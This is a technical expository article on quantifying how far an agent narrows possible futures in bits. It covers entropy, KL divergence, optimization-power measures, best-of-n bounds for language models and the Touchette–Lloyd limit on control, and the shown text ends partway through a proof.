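# Physical and informational bounds on how far an agent can narrow possible futures

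## What it means to narrow possible futures

An agent narrows possible futures when its actions make some outcomes more likely, and others less likely, than they would have been without it. A thermostat does this for the temperature of a room, and a pilot does it for where an aircraft lands. Information theory provides a common unit for such cases, the bit. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss, so an agent that reliably determines which of two equally likely outcomes happens removes one bit. Physics matters because agents learn about their surroundings through imperfect sensors, act through imperfect motors and use energy for both.

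How can we quantify steering? What can we infer from that number about the system that steers, in particular whether it pursues a goal? How much can any system steer, however capable it is?

### States, actions and outcomes

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd set out a simple model of the process: Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), treat control as a kind of communication channel. The environment starts in a state X, which the agent may or may not know. A policy, meaning a rule that may itself be random, picks an action A. The dynamics of the environment then turn the starting state and the action into a final state X′, perhaps with some randomness. In probabilities,

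p(x, a, x′) = p(x) · p(a | x) · p(x′ | x, a).

The agent controls only the middle factor. The policy is blind (open-loop control) if this factor does not vary with x, and sighted (closed-loop or feedback control) if it does.

Suppose a robot is equally likely to start in any of a building's eight rooms. At the end, it is in the intended room with probability 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 is split evenly among the other seven rooms, about 0.014 each.

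An action can leave uncertainty unchanged, reduce it or increase it. The command "move one room clockwise" sends a robot from each starting room to a different final room, so an observer who is unsure where the robot started is just as uncertain about where it ends up. "Drive east until you hit the wall" sends the robot from several starting rooms to the same final room, which reduces uncertainty. A slipping wheel can send the robot from one starting room to any of several final rooms, which increases uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd attribute this added uncertainty to a hidden variable that the agent neither observes nor controls. Anyone who knew the hidden variable could predict the result exactly, so "random" in this model covers ignorance as well as chance.

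Anyone using the model must first decide where the agent ends and the environment begins. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame, which includes this boundary. Suppose a dispatcher types "room 3" and a navigation unit on the robot finds the way. If the dispatcher alone is the agent, the navigation unit belongs to the environment, and the dispatcher need not know where the robot is. If the agent includes both, its actions are turns of the wheels. The right turns depend on the starting room, so the agent has to observe something to get the same result. Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and no formal proof, but at least their point about the boundary is hard to dispute. From here on, the dispatcher is the agent.

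### Three choices that come before any count

No count in bits exists until someone has fixed an outcome space, a coarse-graining and a passive baseline.

The outcome space is the set of end states counted as distinct. Coarse-graining means treating many detailed states as one outcome. For example, "in room 3" covers every position in the room, every battery level and every arrangement of dust on the floor. *First and Second Law of Quantum Thermodynamics* (2020), which uses a coarse-grained definition of entropy, distinguishes two decisions: which variables to look at and how finely to divide them. The physical setup often settles the first. In an experiment, the second depends on the precision of the measurement. The paper quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that one must decide at the outset "which macroscopic variables or degrees of freedom we shall measure and/or control".

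How we divide the possible outcomes changes the answer a good deal, even though the robot does the same thing each time. If we count rooms, the robot's arrival removes about 2.25 bits of uncertainty (the formula comes below). If we count only which of two four-room wings it is in, it removes 0.68 of the initial 1 bit. If we divide every room into quarters, it removes 4.05 of the initial 5 bits, assuming it always parks at a charger in one corner when it reaches the right room but may stop anywhere in the wrong rooms when it goes astray.

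However, a finer division raises the figure only where the agent controls the extra detail. If the robot came to rest at random within whichever room it reached, dividing each room into quarters would add 2 bits to the uncertainty both before and after, and the difference would stay at 2.25 bits. Continuous quantities such as position have to be divided in some way. Touchette and Lloyd point out that an exactly known position has an entropy of minus infinity, so they divide the space into cells of a chosen size.

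The passive baseline is the probability distribution over outcomes if the agent did nothing or took some stated default action. An idle robot on a level floor stays where it is, so here the baseline gives each room probability 1/8, the same as the starting distribution. The two differ if the floor slopes so that an idle robot rolls into room 3. Uncertainty then falls by 3 bits even though the agent did nothing, and comparing the final distribution with the starting one, rather than with the baseline, would wrongly credit the agent with that reduction.

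*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post that reviews several proposed measures, assumes that a default distribution is available. A commenter objected that finding this distribution is the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and to write down the default probabilities one must already know much of what the measure was supposed to reveal, namely how hard the task is. The objection identifies the difficulty correctly, but some counts are still meaningful because an experimenter can often switch the agent off and watch what happens. This can be done in an afternoon with a robot. It is not clear what "doing nothing" would mean for a central bank, so the baseline in that case is a convention that whoever does the counting has to state.

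### Four quantities in bits

Entropy is the average uncertainty of a distribution:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Claude Shannon introduced entropy as a measure of information in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest, at log₂ n, when all n outcomes are equally likely. If a robot is equally likely to be in any of eight rooms, the entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the robot then moves and reaches the intended room nine times in ten, with the other seven rooms equally likely when it fails, the intended room contributes −0.9 × log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.14 bits and the others together contribute −0.1 × log₂(0.1/7) ≈ 0.61. The total is about 0.75 bits, so the robot has removed about 2.25. Most of the remaining entropy comes from the one trip in ten that goes wrong, because the robot could then be in any of seven rooms.

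Mutual information is the number of bits, on average, by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

Here H(X | Y) is the average entropy that X still has for someone who knows Y. The mutual information I(X; Y) is symmetric in X and Y. Suppose a sensor reports which wing the robot is in and is wrong once in a hundred readings. A perfect wing sensor would supply 1 bit. Shannon worked out the equivalent case for a telegraph-like channel that carries 1,000 binary digits a second with 1% of them wrong. The channel conveys 919 bits a second rather than 990, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong and so has 0.081 bits of uncertainty about every digit, including the correct ones. The wing sensor therefore supplies 0.919 of the 3 bits needed to locate the robot. A blind policy is one for which I(X; A), the mutual information between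 starting state and action, is zero.

KL divergence, which takes its name from Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, measures how far one distribution is from another. For discrete outcomes, the definition in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback–Leibler information* becomes

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)].

Let P be the distribution over rooms with the agent at work and Q the passive baseline. With the even baseline of 1/8 per room, the divergence D is 2.25 bits, exactly the entropy removed. The two figures always agree when the baseline is even, but otherwise they can differ widely. Suppose an idle robot drifts to a charging room with probability 0.9, with the remaining 0.1 spread evenly over the other rooms, and the agent sends it to room 3 with the same reliability. The entropy is 0.75 bits either way, so the agent has removed none relative to the baseline. The divergence is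 about 5.3 bits, because the agent has raised the probability of room 3 from 1/70 to 0.9.

Some problems in control theory penalize this divergence. In those that *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) describes, the controller may choose any transition probabilities, and the penalty is their divergence from the passive dynamics, which are the transition probabilities of the system without control. The problem would be trivial without this penalty, because the controller would put all the probability on the most desirable state. *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2014) interprets the same term as the amount by which control changes the system's normal behaviour.

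KL divergence has two awkward features. The order of the distributions matters. For the eight rooms and the even baseline, D(P ‖ Q) is 2.25 bits, but D(Q ‖ P) is 2.38. D(P ‖ Q) is also infinite if the agent can bring about anything to which the baseline gives probability zero. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (2009) uses uncontrolled dynamics that give zero probability to physically impossible transitions, which is harmless because no agent can produce them. But if the baseline makes it certain that an idle robot stays in room 1, D(P ‖ Q) is infinite even for a short trip to room 2. A usable baseline has to give some probability to every outcome the agent can reach, for instance by including the chance that somebody pushes the robot.

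Channel capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output that any choice of inputs can achieve:

capacity = max I(A; X′), over all distributions p(a).

Suppose the dispatcher has eight commands, one per room, and each works with probability 0.9 wherever the robot starts. If the dispatcher uses all eight equally often, the final room has 3 bits of entropy. Knowing the command reduces this to 0.75 bits, so the mutual information is 2.25 bits. If the dispatcher uses only two commands, equally often, the mutual information is 0.81 bits, and with a single command it is zero. Using all eight equally often maximizes the mutual information, so the capacity is 2.25 bits. The capacity depends on the commands available and on how the world responds to them, not on which commands the dispatcher sends. When the input is an agent's actions and the output is a later state, as here, the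 capacity is also called empowerment.

### Certainty, fit to a goal and range of choice

An agent's power over the future can mean that it makes the outcome more certain, that it brings the outcome closer to what somebody wants, or that it could choose among many outcomes. These are easy to confuse, probably because they often go together in a well-made machine.

Entropy measures only how certain the outcome is. As Shannon noted, shuffling the probabilities among the outcomes leaves it unchanged, so it is the same for a robot that is in the right room nine times out of ten as for one that is in one particular wrong room nine times out of ten. Measuring how well the outcomes fit a goal also requires a ranking of them. Optimization power, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), uses such a ranking to express in bits how small a target an agent hits. Measuring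 an agent's range of choice requires no ranking, but it does require knowing what would have happened under commands that nobody sent.

The rooms example can show how all of these differ. In the table, the goal is to have the robot in room 3, except in the last row, where the goal is to keep room 1 empty. The baseline is even in every row.

| Robot | Bits of entropy removed | Chance that the goal is met | Capacity of the commands, in bits |
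|---|---|---|---|
| Eight commands; the dispatcher sends "room 3" | 2.25 | 0.9 | 2.25 |
| Eight commands; the dispatcher has the wrong address and sends "room 5" | 2.25 | 0.014 | 2.25 |
| One built-in routine, which always ends in room 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Eight commands; the dispatcher picks one at random | 0 | 0.125 | 2.25 |
| One built-in routine, which ends in any room but room 1, all equally likely | 0.19 | 1 | 0 |

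The single-routine robot that always reaches room 3 has the best figures for certainty and fit, but it has no range of choice. If the goal changes to room 4, it always fails, while the first robot needs only a different command. The goal in the last row is so broad that meeting it every time removes hardly any uncertainty.

The random dispatcher is the easiest case to misread, because it looks like tight control to anyone who sees the command. That observer has only 0.75 bits of uncertainty about where the robot will end up, while everyone else has the full 3 bits. Touchette and Lloyd stress that stabilizing a system requires lowering the entropy of the final state taken by itself, and that low uncertainty given the controller's state is not enough.

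They acknowledge that studying entropy reduction was a choice. Other tasks call for other criteria, such as the distance to a target point or the divergence from a target distribution, and an engineer who wants to mix or destabilize something will want entropy to go up. On its own, a statement that some system "steers with 20 bits" could refer to any column of the table, and the columns require different evidence. The first two can be estimated by watching enough trips, but the third, capacity, can't be if the dispatcher never varies the command, since a robot that has stood idle all year may have the same 2.25 bits of capacity as one that has been busy every day.

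## Scoring a result: measures of optimization power in bits

To score a result, we can ask how likely one at least that good would have been anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* turns this question into a number. It requires the agent's preference ordering over outcomes and a way to measure sets of outcomes, which in a finite space can be plain counting. The score is

OP(x) = −log₂ (number of outcomes ranked at least as high as x / number of all outcomes).

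Suppose the dispatcher ranks the eight rooms from best to worst and the robot ends up in the second-best. Two of the eight rooms, including that one, are at least as good, so the score is log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. The best room scores 3 bits and the worst scores zero.

Counting amounts to assuming that all outcomes would be equally likely without the agent. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* drops this assumption and uses the passive baseline p instead:

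OP(x) = −log₂ Σ p(y), summed over all y at least as good as x.

A score of 2 bits now means that the baseline had a 1/4 chance of doing at least this well. The idle robot drifts to the charging room nine times in ten. If the dispatcher wants room 3 and doesn't care about the others, arriving in room 3 scores log₂ 70 ≈ 6.1 bits, and arriving anywhere else scores zero. A policy's score is the average over its outcomes, so a dispatcher who succeeds nine times in ten gets about 5.5 bits.

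Yudkowsky meant the score to serve as evidence of an optimizer, because a result that would be very surprising without one suggests that one is present. A commenter replied that this repeats a fallacy familiar from p-values, which give the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance is at work. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would reach at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result is then evidence against an optimizer, although chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. The commenter is right, because we also need to know how likely this particular result would be with an optimizer present, and the score doesn't measure that.

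### Putting the stakes back in

A ranking doesn't record how much better one outcome is than another. *Optimisation Measures* (mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) gives a case where this matters. Three outcomes are equally likely by default and are worth 0, 3 and 4. A policy that always gets the middle outcome has an expected value of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A policy that tosses a coin between the worst and the best has an expected value of 2 but scores 0.79 bits.

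The obvious fix is to use a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher average utility. These numbers have no natural unit or zero point. Multiplying all of them by a positive constant, or adding a constant to each, doesn't change any of the agent's choices, so it shouldn't change a measure of optimization either.

Alex Altair ran into this problem early. In *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012), he wanted a measure with the same sign as the change in expected utility, and he wanted constant optimization power to mean exponential growth, as in a process that reinvests its gains. He tentatively arrived at the rate of change of expected utility divided by its absolute value. For a single step away from the baseline, the analogous formula is

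(E[u] with the agent − E[u] by default) / |E[u] by default|.

If room 3 has utility 1, the other rooms have utility 0, and every room is equally likely at baseline, the dispatcher raises expected utility from 0.125 to 0.9, a gain of 6.2 times the baseline value. Adding 1 to every utility leaves the preferences unchanged but lowers that figure to 0.69. Altair suspected that utility might have a natural zero after all, at the point where an agent has no resources and can do nothing. A commenter objected that this confuses the utility of the present state with the resources for raising the utility of later states.

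Another reply to Altair suggested dividing by a standard deviation instead, which removes both the unit and the zero point. For weak optimizers, a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposed a version that measures improvement over the baseline in standard deviations of the baseline's utility, which gives the dispatcher 2.3. For strong optimizers, the same commenter preferred the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieves, which here is 0.775 out of 0.875, or 89%. Both figures make sense, although they are not in bits.

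The post proposes a measure that still gives a score in bits. It measures every utility from the worst outcome, finds the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from results no worse than the one achieved, and takes the negative logarithm of that share. In the rooms example, the share for room 3 is 100%, because no other room is worth anything, so reaching room 3 scores zero, which is absurd. The post also points out that the score depends on the worst outcome even if that outcome has no chance of happening. Under the post's formula, adding a terrible imaginary outcome raises the score towards the rank score, although the post describes it as lowering the score. If we add "the robot burns down the building" with probability zero and utility minus a million, the score for room 3 rises from 0 to 3 bits.

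These failures have a common cause. *Optimisation Measures* lists six conditions. A measure should vary continuously, stay the same when utilities are rescaled or shifted (two conditions), be zero when expected utility doesn't change, and be higher when expected utility is higher. It should also average properly, so that a coin toss between two policies scores halfway between them. The post proves that only expected utility, shifted so that the default scores zero and expressed in some unit, meets all six, so any other measure must violate at least one.

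Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up the averaging. His measure is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved a result at least as good:

OP = min D(p ‖ p′), over all p′ with at least the expected utility that the agent achieved.

The dispatcher scores 2.38 bits on Garrabrant's measure with the even baseline. If the robot always ends up in room 7 when it misses room 3, its location becomes more predictable, and the divergence from the baseline, D(P ‖ Q), rises from 2.25 to 2.53 bits. Garrabrant's measure stays at 2.38 because the extra predictability doesn't make the robot more likely to reach room 3. However, the measure gives an infinite score to a dispatcher who always succeeds. Taking the divergence in the opposite order, D(p′ ‖ p), gives a more sensible 3 bits for that dispatcher.

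### Expected utility as description length

There is also an exact way to translate utility into bits. johnswentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, starts from a standard fact about codes: if we design the best code for a model q, then describing outcome x takes −log₂ q(x) bits, so likely outcomes get short descriptions. The username belongs to John Wentworth, who builds a model in which better outcomes are more likely:

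q(x) = 2^(αu(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ 2^(αu(y)) and α is any positive number.

The length of the description of x is then

−log₂ q(x) = log₂ Z − αu(x).

Averaging over the distribution P that the agent brings about gives

average length = log₂ Z − α·E[u].

The agent can't change Z or α, so the policy with the highest expected utility is also the one with the shortest average description.

For example, let room 3 be worth 3 and the others 0, with α = 1. Then Z is 8 + 7 = 15, and the description takes 0.91 bits for room 3 and 3.91 bits for any other room. The average is 3.53 bits when the robot is idle and 1.21 bits when the dispatcher is at work. The saving of 2.3 bits equals the gain in expected utility.

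The average length also splits into two parts:

average length = H(P) + D(P ‖ q).

An agent can therefore shorten the description by making the outcome more certain or by bringing the distribution closer to q. For the dispatcher, the two parts are 0.75 and 0.46 bits. (The post reverses the two distributions in the divergence, as a reviewer, Leon Lang, noticed.) If entropy can't fall, the agent can only bring the distribution closer to q, so maximizing utility means making the world resemble a particular model as closely as possible. Another commenter pointed out that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had already represented preferences as a probability distribution in this way.

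The result doesn't provide a scale. Doubling every utility leaves the agent's behavior unchanged but doubles the saving to 4.65 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that the equivalence is real but isn't a useful way to measure optimization in bits. If utility has no upper limit, as for an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, Z can be infinite, and so can the length of every description. Asked about this case, Wentworth replied that the differences between lengths are still well defined. Those differences are enough to compare actions, which was the purpose of the theorem.

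### One case, several scores: the best of 1,024

A simple way to optimize is to generate many candidates at random and keep the best. Engineers do this with language models. The model writes n responses to a prompt, a reward function rates them, and the user gets the highest-rated one. Let n be 1,024, and suppose for now that no two responses tie.

For the rank score, let v be the fraction of ordinary responses that the chosen one beats. The average of v is n/(n + 1), which for n = 1,024 puts the chosen response at the edge of the top 1/1,025, for a score of 10.0 bits. Scoring each result before averaging gives 10.8 bits, because on a logarithmic scale a lucky draw raises the score more than an equally unlucky one lowers it.

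For the KL divergence, we need to know how much selection changes the probability of each response. A single draw is equally likely to have any v between 0 and 1. The best of n has density n·v^(n−1), so the divergence from the sampling distribution is

KL = E[ln(n·v^(n−1))] = ln n + (n − 1)·E[ln v] = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

since E[ln v] = −1/n. This is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and one nat is 1.44 bits. For n = 1,024 it comes to 6.93 − 1.00 = 5.93 nats, or 8.6 bits.

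The two measures differ for two reasons. A method that always drew evenly from the top 1/1,024 of responses would have a KL divergence of exactly 10 bits, but picking the best of 1,024 lands in that top fraction only 63% of the time, which lowers the divergence by almost exactly one nat. The averaged rank score is higher still because it doesn't start from zero. A single random response, with no selection, has a KL divergence of zero but averages 1.44 bits by rank because it beats some of the alternatives by luck.

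The table adds some other measures, assuming that rewards follow a normal distribution.

| Measure | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|
| Rank score at the average percentile | 10.0 bits |
| Average rank score | 10.8 bits |
| KL divergence from the sampling distribution | 8.6 bits |
| Least KL divergence that gives the same expected reward | 7.6 bits |
| Gain in expected reward | 3.25 standard deviations |
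| Saving in description length | Any number, depending on the unit of reward |

The fourth row uses Garrabrant's idea, with the divergence taken in the more convenient order. It shows that about one of the 8.6 bits was unnecessary.

KL divergence has an advantage that the rank score lacks: it limits how much reward selection can gain. For any λ > 0, a standard inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan gives

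λ · (gain in expected reward) ≤ KL + ln E₀[exp(λ(r − E₀[r]))],

where E₀ is the average under the sampling distribution. Suppose the rewards have sub-Gaussian tails, meaning that the last term is at most λ²σ²/2, as it is for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Dividing by λ and choosing the best value, λ = √(2·KL)/σ, we get

gain in expected reward ≤ σ√(2·KL), with KL in nats.

For the best of 1,024 samples, the limit is 3.44σ, and the actual gain with normally distributed rewards is 3.25σ. Doubling the limit takes four times the divergence, or about 55 billion samples instead of 1,024.

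Researchers had already noticed that the reward of tuned language models grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that this growth rate is an upper bound when the reward has sub-Gaussian tails under the original model. The bound covers best-of-n selection and training that rewards a model while keeping it close to the original. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) treats training as maximizing expected reward under a fixed cap on KL divergence. The solution multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(r/λ) and rescales, so it is Wentworth's construction with the original model as the starting point. With normally distributed rewards, this solution reaches Mroueh's bound exactly.

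The assumption about tails matters a lot. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t², for t of at least 1. Shifting a probability of 0.001 onto rewards above a million adds less than 0.03 bits of divergence but raises the expected reward by about 2,000. Because a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small effect in a case like this, the 2026 paper develops separate bounds for heavy tails. Rewards that stay between 0 and 1 always satisfy the assumption, with σ at most 1/2, but the limit may then be useless. At 1,024 samples it is 1.72, although no policy could gain more than 1.

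The formula for the divergence, ln n − (n − 1)/n, can overstate it when there are few possible responses. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the formula with the exact divergence for 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 equally likely responses. As n grows, the exact divergence levels off, while the formula's value keeps rising. With ten responses, the divergence can't exceed log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, however many samples we take, but the formula gives 8.6 bits for n = 1,024. The paper proposes a better estimator for such cases. For short answers, or for prompts to which the model nearly always gives the same answer, the formula probably overstates how much selection took place.

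Finally, the reward function is usually a stand-in for what people want. Mroueh extends the limit from this proxy reward to the true reward, where the gain is smaller because the proxy contains errors and overestimates some responses. The divergence is the same whether the selected responses are better or merely score higher. Changes that nobody cares about also increase it. If a model used two equally good greetings equally often and training makes it always use one, that adds 1 bit.

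### How the scores go wrong

**The space and the baseline.** If the building gets a new wing with eight undesirable rooms, counting gives 4 bits for reaching the best room instead of 3, although the robot makes the same trip. Dividing the original seven undesirable rooms into quarters instead raises the score to 4.9 bits. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the measure seems to depend more on the size of the problem space than on anything else, which is a fair criticism of the counting version. Using baseline probabilities mostly solves the problem. Dividing a room into quarters also divides its probability, so the total probability of reaching a room at least as good as the one achieved stays the same.

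We still have to choose the baseline, which is what would happen without the optimizer. Altair asked what it means for an optimizer to be absent. Is its matter gone, is it present but inactive, or did it never exist? He found the question manageable for an AI in a box but hard for evolution or a forest fire. One reply suggested replacing the optimizer's output with random noise. If an AI affects the world only through a network cable, the baseline would treat every possible signal as equally likely. This separates skill from physical power, so that a paralysed person doesn't count as less intelligent for being unable to raise an arm. Altair objected that random outputs can be very destructive. A car with random inputs jerks around and hits things, while a car with no driver stays still, so a noise baseline would give credit for leaving the car parked.

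In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), Stuart Armstrong objected that bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. He argued that we have no reason to fear an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. Commenters replied that the small improvement is a fact about the problem. If half of all solutions already achieve 99% of the possible value, another 100 bits can't add much, and we can see this because the measure is separate from value.

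It isn't clear that bits measure difficulty either. Another commenter compared subtraction with finding truth values that satisfy a logical formula, which no known method does quickly in every case. If the two problems are set up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, a pocket calculator scores as high as a machine that could solve some of the hardest problems in computing. Wentworth's critics gave similar examples. The commenter localdeity pointed out that typing 100 chosen digits narrows the possibilities by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰, and becoming a trillionaire by only about 10¹², but typing the digits is far easier. Arranging ten heavy rocks along the top row of a wall of a hundred cubbyholes takes the same number of bits as arranging them along the bottom row, but more work.

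Wentworth replied that lifting the rocks uses energy that could have improved something else, so a count that covered the rest of the world would include that lost improvement. localdeity answered that spending stored energy usually turns it into waste heat, which has many more possible states, and that the number of extra states needn't match how much we would say was lost. localdeity has the better argument, because the bits measure how rare a result is under the baseline, and rarity is only sometimes a good guide to effort.

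**Goals inferred from the result.** Any sequence of 30 coin flips scores 30 bits if we suppose that somebody wanted exactly that sequence. *Measuring Optimization Power* corrects for this by subtracting the number of bits needed to state the goal. Naming the sequence takes 30 bits, so the net score is zero and the supposed goal explains nothing. A goal does better if it is short to state and predicts further results. Without this correction, if we tried every possible goal and kept the one with the highest score, we would probably conclude that everyone wants the laws of physics to hold and is succeeding perfectly, as a commenter on Armstrong's post noted.

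**Help from the surroundings.** One commenter proposed an example with two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but the scores are vastly different. The commenter thought that a measure should also reflect how the agent got the result.

The choice of baseline can help here. Suppose the building's staff carry the robot to room 3 whenever the dispatcher sends any command. The dispatcher scores 3 bits for room 3 compared with silence, because sending a command made the difference. The score is zero compared with random commands, because the robot would have ended up in room 3 whatever the command said. Both scores are correct.

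The post *Meaning and Agency*, quoted in a comment on *Optimisation Measures*, develops this problem with the example of a passenger being driven to the airport by a friend. The passenger can't predict the turns but can predict the arrival. To score the friend's driving, we would compare it with random turns. But the passenger's actual expectations already include a friend who knows the way, so we have to remove the friend's competence and leave everything else unchanged. Doing this in general seems to require a way to detect agents, and if we had one, we might not need the score to find them.

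Someone who knew everything could still see optimization, because the score depends on how likely the result would have been without the agent. A commenter gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the room would be tidy with probability 1/2,048 without the robot, the robot scores 11 bits, even if the observer knows in advance that it will succeed. This answers the more radical objection that someone who knew everything would never be surprised and so would never see any optimization.

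### Choosing a measure

The rank score suits cases like the tidying robot, where the goal is known in advance and we can find the baseline by leaving the robot out. The baseline has to come from enough data or a model we trust, since a dozen trials will almost never include a one-in-2,048 event. If some successes are worth much more than others, it is better to report the gain in expected utility in its own unit, such as lives or dollars. If there is no such unit, we can report the gain in standard deviations or as a share of the possible improvement, provided the agents being compared have the same goal.

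KL divergence is the right measure of how far selection or training has moved a language model from its starting point. It doesn't require a ranking of outcomes, and it limits the gain in reward if the tails of the reward distribution are light enough. It should be reported with a separate measurement of the true objective. Garrabrant's measure also helps estimate how much of the movement was necessary. Wentworth's equivalence is best used in proofs, where its arbitrary scale doesn't matter.

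None of these scores measures how clever a system is. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, one critic argued that exhaustive search would get the highest score, since it always finds the best answer eventually. Armstrong replied that the score belongs to a particular system with its hardware and its deadline, and a search that runs out of time achieves nothing. That is a good defence, but it means that a faster computer raises the score with no change to the program. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) makes the related point that Yudkowsky's definition can't help to identify the pace of AI development. To do that, we would need to fix the tasks and record the time, computing power and number of attempts along with the results.

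## Bounding entropy reduction by what the agent observes

An agent can score well on any of these measures without knowing anything about the state of its surroundings, because some surroundings narrow the possible futures mostly by themselves. But how much further the agent can reduce entropy is limited by how much it observes. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) proves that each bit a controller gathers about a system lets it remove at most one bit of entropy beyond the most it could remove without observing the system.

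If we know how much an agent sees, we can use this limit to cap the entropy it removes. If an agent removes more entropy than any blind policy could, we can conclude that its actions depend on the state of the environment and put a lower bound, in bits, on that dependence.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby found a forerunner of this limit in the 1950s while working on cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines, organisms and organizations. In his model, a disturbance D threatens an outcome O, and a regulator R sees the disturbance and responds. *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso, 2015) gives the example of a driver, who should brake if a pedestrian steps into the road and switch on the wipers if it starts to rain, and so needs more than one control.

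Ashby measured the variety of a set by the base-2 logarithm of the number of different things in it. He assumed that under any fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. It follows that

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R).

Suppose the building's eight rooms form a ring, and every command has the form "move k rooms clockwise". The starting room is the disturbance, with a variety of 3 bits. If the dispatcher has one command, the robot can end up in any of the eight rooms. With two commands, "stay" and "move four rooms", a dispatcher who knows the starting room can confine the robot to four rooms. No other pair does better, because each command brings at most one starting room to any given final room. Four commands can confine the robot to two rooms, and eight commands to one.

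Having enough responses isn't sufficient, because the regulator also has to choose the right one. A dispatcher who picks among all eight commands at random has 3 bits of variety and no control. The entropy version of the law, as Girolami and colleagues state it, covers this case:

H(O) ≥ H(D) − H(R) + H(R | D).

The last term, H(R | D), is the uncertainty that remains about the response once the disturbance is known. It is zero if the disturbance determines the response. For the random dispatcher it equals H(R), so the two cancel and the outcome is as uncertain as the disturbance. In general, H(R) − H(R | D) is the mutual information between response and disturbance, and the regulator can't lower the entropy by more than that.

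Some systems stay stable without a regulator, which cyberneticists call buffering. A house with thick walls, for example, keeps a fairly even temperature by itself. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* accounts for buffering by subtracting a constant K from the right-hand side of the inequality. A popular version of the law, that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces, leaves out K and is false in general. The article's counterexample is a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment using only two actions, increasing or decreasing its rate of random movement. A roof is perhaps a clearer counterexample, since it keeps out every pattern of rain without taking any action.

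*Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) describes an extended law that includes buffering, B, as well as the regulator's knowledge. With A for the action, we can write it as

H(D) − H(O) ≤ B + I(A; D).

This is very close to Touchette and Lloyd's result. However, B only stands for whatever damping the system has, and they replaced it with a quantity we can calculate.

### Blind and sighted policies

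Ear plugs reduce noise blindly, muffling a drill and a conversation alike without adjusting to either. They still lower the entropy of what the wearer hears, because they turn many different faint sounds into silence.

Noise-cancelling headphones are sighted. A microphone picks up the incoming sound, and a speaker plays an inverted copy that cancels much of it, so the action has high mutual information with the initial state. With the electronics off, the headphones act only as ear plugs, so comparing the two settings shows how much the microphone contributes. If the speaker played an inverted recording of a different sound, it would only add to the noise.

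Touchette and Lloyd's theorem compares the two kinds of policy. Let ΔH = H(X) − H(X′) be the entropy that a policy removes. Then

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; A),

where ΔH_blind is the most entropy that any blind policy can remove from any starting distribution.

To find the blind term, we only need to consider policies that always take the same action. A blind policy that chooses at random produces a mixture of the distributions its actions would produce, and the entropy of a mixture is at least the average entropy of its components. So at least one of the actions, taken every time, reduces entropy at least as much as the random policy does.

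The blind term is easy to calculate if the starting state and the action fully determine the final state. An action then lowers entropy only by sending different starting states to the same final state. If m is the largest number of starting states that any one action sends to the same final state, the blind term is log₂ m bits. A blind policy achieves this reduction when the starting state is equally likely to be any of those m states. For "move k rooms clockwise", m is 1 and the blind term is zero. If "drive east until you hit the wall" takes a robot from any of four rooms to the same room, the blind term is at least 2 bits.

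The blind term depends on where we draw the agent's boundary. If the agent is just the dispatcher who always sends "room 3", the blind term is 2.25 bits, which is all the entropy the robot removes. If the agent also includes the navigation unit, its actions are movements around the ring, which can't remove entropy blindly even if the wheels sometimes slip at random, so this larger agent has to observe at least 2.25 bits.

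In a chaotic system, every available action may drive nearby states apart. The blind term is then negative, and the controller must observe the system just to keep its entropy from rising. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit: to hold a system in a steady state, the controller must receive information at least as fast as the system would gain entropy if control stopped.

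### The proof

Touchette and Lloyd first proved the theorem by adding an environment to the system and the controller, so that the whole was closed and its total entropy stayed constant. Their 2004 paper gives a more elementary proof that also shows when the limit is loose.

For example, the robot is equally likely to start in any of the eight rooms on the ring, and a perfect sensor reports whether it is in rooms 1 to 4 or rooms 5 to 8. The robot stays put in the first case and moves four rooms clockwise in the second, so its action has 1 bit of mutual information with its starting room.

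First, pick an action a and consider only the occasions on which the policy takes it. On those occasions, the starting state has the distribution p(x | a), which follows from Bayes' rule:

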